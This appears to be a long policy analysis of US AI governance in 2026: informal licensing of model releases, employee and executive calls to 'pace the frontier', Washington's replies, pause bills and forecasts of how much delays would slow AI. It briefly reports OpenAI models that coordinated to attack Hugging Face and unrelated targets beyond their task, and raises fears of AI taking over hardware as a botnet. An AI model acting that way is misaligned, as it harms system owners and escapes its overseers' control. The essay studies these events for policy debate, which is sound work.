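Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, wrote about a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for Lawfare. He had argued in an article for his think tank that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amounted to one, and that the government now decided what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could use it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the same diagnosis in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26.

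"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on the two companies, but an ordinary licensing law would also give them a published standard, a procedure for applying and a way to appeal. Conner worries that without these, officials could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

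At the end of July, the agencies finished the framework that the June order called for. The White House showed it to selected companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Because it excludes open models, it exempts most Chinese developers and is a poor defence against hacking tools that anyone can download.

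Allen (2026) announced in September, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued for the framework and related records. The group had also asked which laws authorised the framework. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

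Keeping the hacking tests secret could stop developers from training their models to do well on them, but it is harder to see why the public can't know which laws the government is relying on.

### Aviation safety or a "DMV for AI"

In June Amodei also proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, as in aviation. Manufacturers must show that a new aircraft design meets published safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the regulator can ground the aircraft later if a defect appears. Anthropic's statement on June 12 was consistent with this approach. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November Amodei included outside testing in a wider plan for legislation.

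Sacks criticised this kind of regulation in August, after Amodei had defended Anthropic's policies on X. He said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, which would put America at a disadvantage because China would not accept the same constraints. He also accused Amodei of thinking frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, and said his own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

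Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither example shows that an AI agency would work quickly. An understaffed one could easily hold up a model for longer than 19 days, as Chinese regulators did with Baidu's chatbot in 2023. But in June 2026 the companies had to wait for approval even though there was no agency, and they didn't know what would satisfy the officials. Sacks's worry about centralised power also applies more strongly to the June arrangement, which let one cabinet secretary decide who used a model, than to an agency that must follow a published standard and defend its decisions in court.

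### High stakes and weak rules

These events do not fit the escalation version of the distortion claim. Officials restricted two models within a day of coming to believe that the models were dangerous, even though the race with China was central to their policy. Fear of China was one of their reasons for acting, because a country that wants to stay ahead also wants to keep its best technology from its rival.

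Securitisation theory fits the June controls better because it allows for restraint as well as a race. But officials described the threat as a foreign power using AI to hack, which was alarming without any warning about extinction. A critic could still argue that years of dramatic warnings from Anthropic had prepared officials to believe the worst about its products. The more immediate cause was Anthropic's April announcement about what Mythos could do.

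The race argument may have influenced the form of the controls more than their existence. It helped delay the May order, and the version Trump signed had a shorter review and no compulsory powers. When officials then decided that a model was too dangerous to leave on sale, they had no law written for that purpose, so they used export controls. According to Just Security's analysis, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI.

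For a few weeks the administration had more control over individual releases than SB 53 or the EU AI Act requires, but companies could not read the rules in advance and the public could not check whether officials applied them fairly. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, was again voluntary.

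## The September 2026 call to slow down and Washington's answer

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a cautious request for the US government to help them slow the technology's development. On September 12, the heads of the largest companies backed a stronger request, and by the next day both President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken against it.

### The July letter

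On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories thought that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

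The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down yet, Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

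Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An early count found 546 signatories from Anthropic, about 10 percent of its staff, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Simon Willison's weblog later gave a total of 1,324. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, was conspicuously absent.

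The letter does not mention extinction. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI might kill everyone, approved of the omission because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants a global off switch, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop. The vague wording let them all sign, but it also made it easy for an opponent to treat the whole group as wanting a ban.

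Altman was also becoming more open to a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs facing prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within nine days, the first post had 172 million views.

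Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in the company when he left. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Mok observes that such numbers are personal estimates.

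Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), four days later. He recalls that he saw little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them to make future AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two of that research, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

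Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had worked together and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's hardware as a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a catastrophe though far short of extinction.

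His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
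2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

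### How China limits the plan

Amodei accepted much of the race argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports that under the second step democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He thought a Chinese project might lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore also wanted tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's.

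These conditions leave little room for slowing down. In Raschka's comparison, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind American ones that summer, whereas Amodei had hoped for a lead of a year or two. The export controls could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down. But they would also give China a reason to see the plan as hostile, which would make the third step harder.

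Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a country can lead in benchmark scores, robotics or the number of factories using AI, and that a better model does not build drones by itself. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it would be an obedient weapon for China. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei's passage covers both possibilities. Bauschard's more serious worry is that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage.

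Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this as evidence that Amodei was agitating for a new cold war. Others thought he was too soft. Leavy (2026) called the plan a gift to China in the title of an article for UnHerd, a British website, and praised Trump's instincts on the subject.

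### What the other executives endorsed

Musk replied within about an hour, "Dario is right". He had signed the 2023 pause letter, but his company had not joined the July one. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through", and pointed to his company's proposal for an industry standards body.

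Of the three, only Altman committed his company to anything specific, and none named a limit on the pace of development. News reports nevertheless described the replies as support for a coordinated slowdown. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) also wrote in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement endorsing one. If they meant the July letter, they overstated it, since the signatories had asked only for the means to slow down later.

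Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, objected to letting the industry decide its own speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position benefits if all the companies agree to keep their current positions. Karpf's objection is a reason for the government to set the rules, and Amodei had asked it to make at least the first step compulsory.

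### The replies from Washington

On September 13, during a trip to Ireland, Trump spoke about the calls to slow down. He told reporters that the government could put up guardrails, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He repeated that "whoever wins AI wins". On Truth Social he named Amodei, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argued that China would be the main winner from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as the third day in a row that he had resisted calls for safety rules.

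David Sacks defended light regulation alongside him. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also said that Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that focus on existential risk and favour government controls. Coxon said he had acted alone. Coordination would not explain why Hubinger and others who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him.

Bessent took a milder position. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that AI companies should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important.

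Johnson gave the fullest answer. Murphy reported that Johnson said on CNN it was "fine" if the executives wanted to slow down, and that they should meet members of Congress to find the right balance, but warned that regulation could "smother American innovation". Two days later he told reporters that the companies "can self-regulate" and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Reuters also quoted him as favouring independent auditors and transparency, which he called "really important ideas that can be guardrails". He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but was sure Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another" at their coming summit.

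Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including some Republicans, called for urgent action after Coxon's posts, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a kill switch in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, announcing a bill to "pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether".

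### What "no moratorium" answered

Both conditions for the all-or-nothing route were present in September 2026, since there was a demand for a pause and there were opponents who could use it against milder proposals. The table compares the main proposals with Johnson's reported remarks.

| Proposal | Would AI development stop? | What Johnson said on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| July letter: develop tools for a possible slowdown | No | No direct answer |
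| Amodei: evaluators inside every frontier company, by law | No | "I think you need independent auditors", without saying a law should require them |
| Amodei: shared limits on speed among companies in democracies | No, but it would slow | Companies can slow themselves down if they want |
| Amodei: agreements with authoritarian governments | No, but it might slow | Trump and Xi should make commitments, but without a transnational agency |
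| Sanders and Casar: pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence | Yes | "We cannot have a moratorium" |

Johnson's "no moratorium" therefore addressed the plan that Sanders and Casar had already announced. It did not address the executives' call for a slowdown, which had prompted his remark on CNN, because the executives had not asked Congress to halt development. Amodei has kept to that position, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

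Johnson's confusion was partly understandable, because Amodei's second step could lead to a government-enforced speed limit, which would be a pause in the broad sense of an enforced slowdown. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that until someone works this out, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. In his view, a pause stops development and restarts it later, while pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as the risks change.

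When Johnson did address the request, he told companies to slow themselves down. This missed the difficulty they had described, which is that none of them wants to slow down alone. An agreement to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned that problem when he signed the July letter, and it is probably part of what Amodei meant by legal difficulties. Government permission would remove the antitrust problem without stopping any training run.

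Still, the demand for a pause doesn't seem to have defeated a milder rule. None of the coverage identifies a lawmaker who supported a milder rule and then turned against it because of the Sanders plan. The House had only four working days left before the election, and its leaders planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. They showed no interest in a broader bill. The FRONTIER Act, which includes outside audits, had been waiting since July. Johnson and Trump had been using the China argument against state AI laws since 2025, and they then applied it to the pause proposal.

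Extreme warnings could also weaken regulation by discrediting the people who make them, even if no one were proposing a pause. The senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to learn about it themselves. The claim that existential-risk talk distorts the debate by diverting attention from other issues depends on those issues competing for attention, and a select committee would ease that competition if it did free up those staff.

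The escalation version fits Trump's answer poorly, because he rejected the warnings. He had thought AI was powerful enough to decide the contest with China since well before Coxon resigned, but he dismissed the idea that it might get out of control. Amodei fits better because he worried about both losing control of AI and losing to China, and the second worry limited how far he thought America should slow down. Even so, he wanted more regulation than existed at the time.

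### The view from Beijing and the Trump–Xi summit

The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, saw little disagreement in Washington. In Qi's September 16 article, Chinese experts argue that the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse both aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said a country that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no American company would slow down. Zhou Mi, who researches trade at an academy in Beijing, blamed an American habit of assuming that any country that gets ahead will push the others down.

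Amodei's own words partly support this reading, since he said he wanted to protect the American lead and paired his slowdown with measures to hold China back. But the reading doesn't explain the first step, which would place inspectors inside American companies whatever China did. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face attack, a pause that Ma's prediction would rule out. The article also quotes nobody who believes the safety concerns are sincere.

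China's Foreign Ministry was less dismissive of cooperation. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development.

Later that month Trump hosted Xi in Washington for three days. The visit brought no major breakthroughs, but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House called the planned AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

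The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The name may therefore just mean talks about AI, although it suggests talks about machines that surpass humanity.

For example, if a model tested in one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use an incident channel to explain that it was an accident. The channel does not limit what either country builds, and the published statements describe no inspections. The summit therefore produced a small part of Amodei's third step. It also weakens the race argument's premise that China will not cooperate, but only slightly, because a government gives up far less by agreeing to talk than by agreeing to slow down.

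### The White House Accord

On September 29, just over two weeks after writing that AI needed no guardrail except a president, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI but did not change the legal definition.

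On December 3, the White House set deadlines for the commitments, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

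The Accord resembles Amodei's first step, but an auditor hired by a company may have far less access than an evaluator working inside it every day. The Accord contains nothing as strong as his second step, a shared limit on speed. Trump also did not require outside audits, which the FRONTIER Act would make compulsory for the largest developers.

In September an alarming warning was followed by an unenforceable promise, which seems to fit Kayser-Bril's charge against the industry. But this time the head of a leading company had asked governments to impose binding rules on his whole industry, and the US government preferred promises. A sceptic could answer that executives risk little by requesting laws they don't expect to get. Amodei's offer to admit evaluators did not depend on a law, though, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic honours it.

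The warnings may even have produced the Accord, since Trump had shown no interest in new commitments before the alarm of early September. But he had other reasons to act. An election was five weeks away, and AI was becoming unpopular. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community.

### The November midterms

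Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, after a campaign in which AI was a newly prominent issue. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Two months after the most widely read extinction warning so far, candidates had not dropped these present or near-term concerns in favour of rogue superintelligence. This is further evidence against the claim that existential-risk talk diverts attention from such concerns.

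AI does not seem to have decided many votes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, found that AI mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. This might reflect voters' views on AI, but in a Democratic landslide it could also reflect which candidates each side had backed.

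Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Some Democrats had promised this before the election. Representative Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not decided whether to create the select committee. Any bill the Democrats pass will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

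## The late-2026 pause proposals and the cost of delay

When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, some of them will try to stop the development of the most powerful AI. Dario Amodei has proposed slowing companies down without a general halt. Either approach would have drawbacks, including delayed benefits for people and more time for rivals to gain ground.

### What would stop, and what would end the pause

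Signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked for a pause of at least six months. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. They set no date and did not say who would enforce the prohibition. Under their proposal, companies could still train models that fall short of superintelligence.

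Senator Bernie Sanders turned such demands into bills. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop construction of new data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would keep the halt in place until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. That law would have to cover workers, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity, so Sanders was asking Congress to address both present harms and the risk of extinction.

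Sanders cited the industry's own leaders for support. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* notes that Demis Hassabis said in January he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The bill would have stopped American construction of AI data centers without waiting for anyone else, though it would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections.

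On September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both. Companies would also have to pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban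 Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

Under the bill's first definition, a machine that merely equals humans would count as "superintelligence", a term most people use for a machine far beyond any human. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. If it does, the permanent ban could apply to a product already on sale, and the temporary pause would hardly matter.

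The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. On December 2 Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, but Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president has that power. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January. He is also due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI but can't bring this bill to a vote if it returns to Commerce.

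Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst, joined him days later. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she wants an immediate halt to developing the most advanced models, building new data centres, and selling powerful chips to China. She argues on national security grounds. Slotkin (2026) wrote that the "first step" was a bipartisan joint committee of Congress with full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946.

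Combining a pause with a halt to chip sales partly answers the race argument, because it slows both countries. It would not stop Chinese companies from using the chips they already have or can make.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave three reasons for opposing a general pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He instead outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits tied to capability, and a waiting period.

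The waiting period targets the use of AI to speed up AI development. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could continue research with its older models and start training its next model.

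A delay on internal use is hard to enforce because a company could use a model internally without telling anyone. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor. The waiting period would start then, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already loose.

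Amodei's plan goes further than the waiting period. The government could also block a release or an internal training run if the model lacked safeguards to match its abilities. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh called this close to a licence to train, and thought it was the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay and the one that got the least attention. An agency with that power could in effect pause one company at a time. Altman and Brockman published an essay the same day as Amodei's calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but they gave government no role in enforcing them.

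Some researchers think all this is much too little. In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In December Lifland, one of its forecasters, wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, Lifland wrote, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

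| Proposal | What stops | What ends it | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 | Building new data centres | A federal law protecting the public from AI | Congress writes the law |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a regulator has rules and reviews models | A new cabinet-level agency |
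| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a much stronger model to build the next one | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | A qualified agency |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | AI research and development | A deal with China, or the failure of talks | The US government, then both governments |
| Slotkin, December 2026 | The most advanced models, new data centres, chip sales to China | She wants Congress to write lasting rules | A joint committee of Congress would oversee the industry |

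### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

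The AI Futures Project ran the delay through its forecasting model and got a much smaller number. Lifland reported that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

Six weeks is the delay to one company's training run, while the estimate of 2 to 3 days is for how much later AI becomes dangerous, which also depends on all the research that continues in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can spend those six weeks finding better training methods, with help from the models they already have. The run that starts in January will use those methods, so the finished model should be better than one started in November would have been. This makes up for most of the lost time. The delay also happens only once, and it does not bind OpenAI or Google.

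A waiting period is different because it keeps researchers from using their best research tool each time there is a new model. Anthropic has adopted a short one as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff can use it, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the forecasts, this two-week rule achieves more than the six-week delay.

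| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
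| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The last two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The total delay is longer than a single wait because companies would go through several generations of models before superintelligence. But it is shorter than all the waits combined because research continues during each wait with the last model to finish its own, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

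In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, calculated the total delay without that correction. He assumed that six more generations remained before the point of no return and that no progress happened during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considered those assumptions generous and still found the offer hopelessly small. The 37-day estimate is less than half of his.

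All these forecasts use the same model, so Gould and Bostock's result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high, and he assumed the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. His group wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to emphasise how little the milder steps achieve. Still, the direction of the result is easy to believe. If the forecasts are roughly right, a 60-day wait would provide far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

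Anthropic's six weeks could still be useful, because the company's stated purpose was better security and alignment, and the forecasts measure neither. A model that thieves can't steal is safer even if it arrives on nearly the same day.

### Delay measured in doublings

Calendar time is a poor measure of a delay when AI changes so quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. To convert a delay into doublings, divide it by 3.6 months, which is about 110 days:

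- six weeks: 42 / 110 ≈ 0.4 doublings;
- 60 days: 60 / 110 ≈ 0.5 doublings;
- 90 days: 90 / 110 ≈ 0.8 doublings.

METR found that the best public models could handle some tasks of up to 27 hours. If METR's trend continued, that time horizon would reach about 35 hours after six weeks and 48 hours after 90 days. If a government halted frontier progress for 90 days, the best models would therefore end that period with a little over half the time horizon they would otherwise have had.

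The conversion assumes that the trend continues at a steady rate and that a delay holds back the whole frontier for its full length. Anthropic's pretraining delay does not hold back the frontier that much. If the AI Futures Project is right, the loss is 2 or 3 days, or about 0.02 doublings instead of 0.4. The steady rate is doubtful too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another METR report, which found capabilities at Anthropic advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, six weeks would equal nearly 0.8 doublings. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, and a model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon.

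### Bostrom's case against waiting too long

Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make people worry about extinction, also makes the strongest argument about the human toll of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die from a risky operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

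He begins with a choice between building it now and never building it. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average. If rejuvenation gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

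Congress is considering a delay rather than a permanent ban, so it is more useful to calculate the effects of a delay. In a simplified version, let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, *m* the share of people who die each year, and *d* the length of the delay in years. This version counts only people now alive and assumes that a success saves everyone who lives to see it.

If developers go ahead now, a share 1 − *p* of people can expect to benefit. If they wait, a share *m* × *d* dies first, but the risk falls by some amount, *r*. Waiting is better for people now alive if

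(1 − *p* + *r*) × (1 − *m* × *d*) > 1 − *p*.

For a short delay, this means *r* must exceed roughly (1 − *p*) × *m* × *d*. The factor 1 − *p* accounts for people who die during the delay but would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

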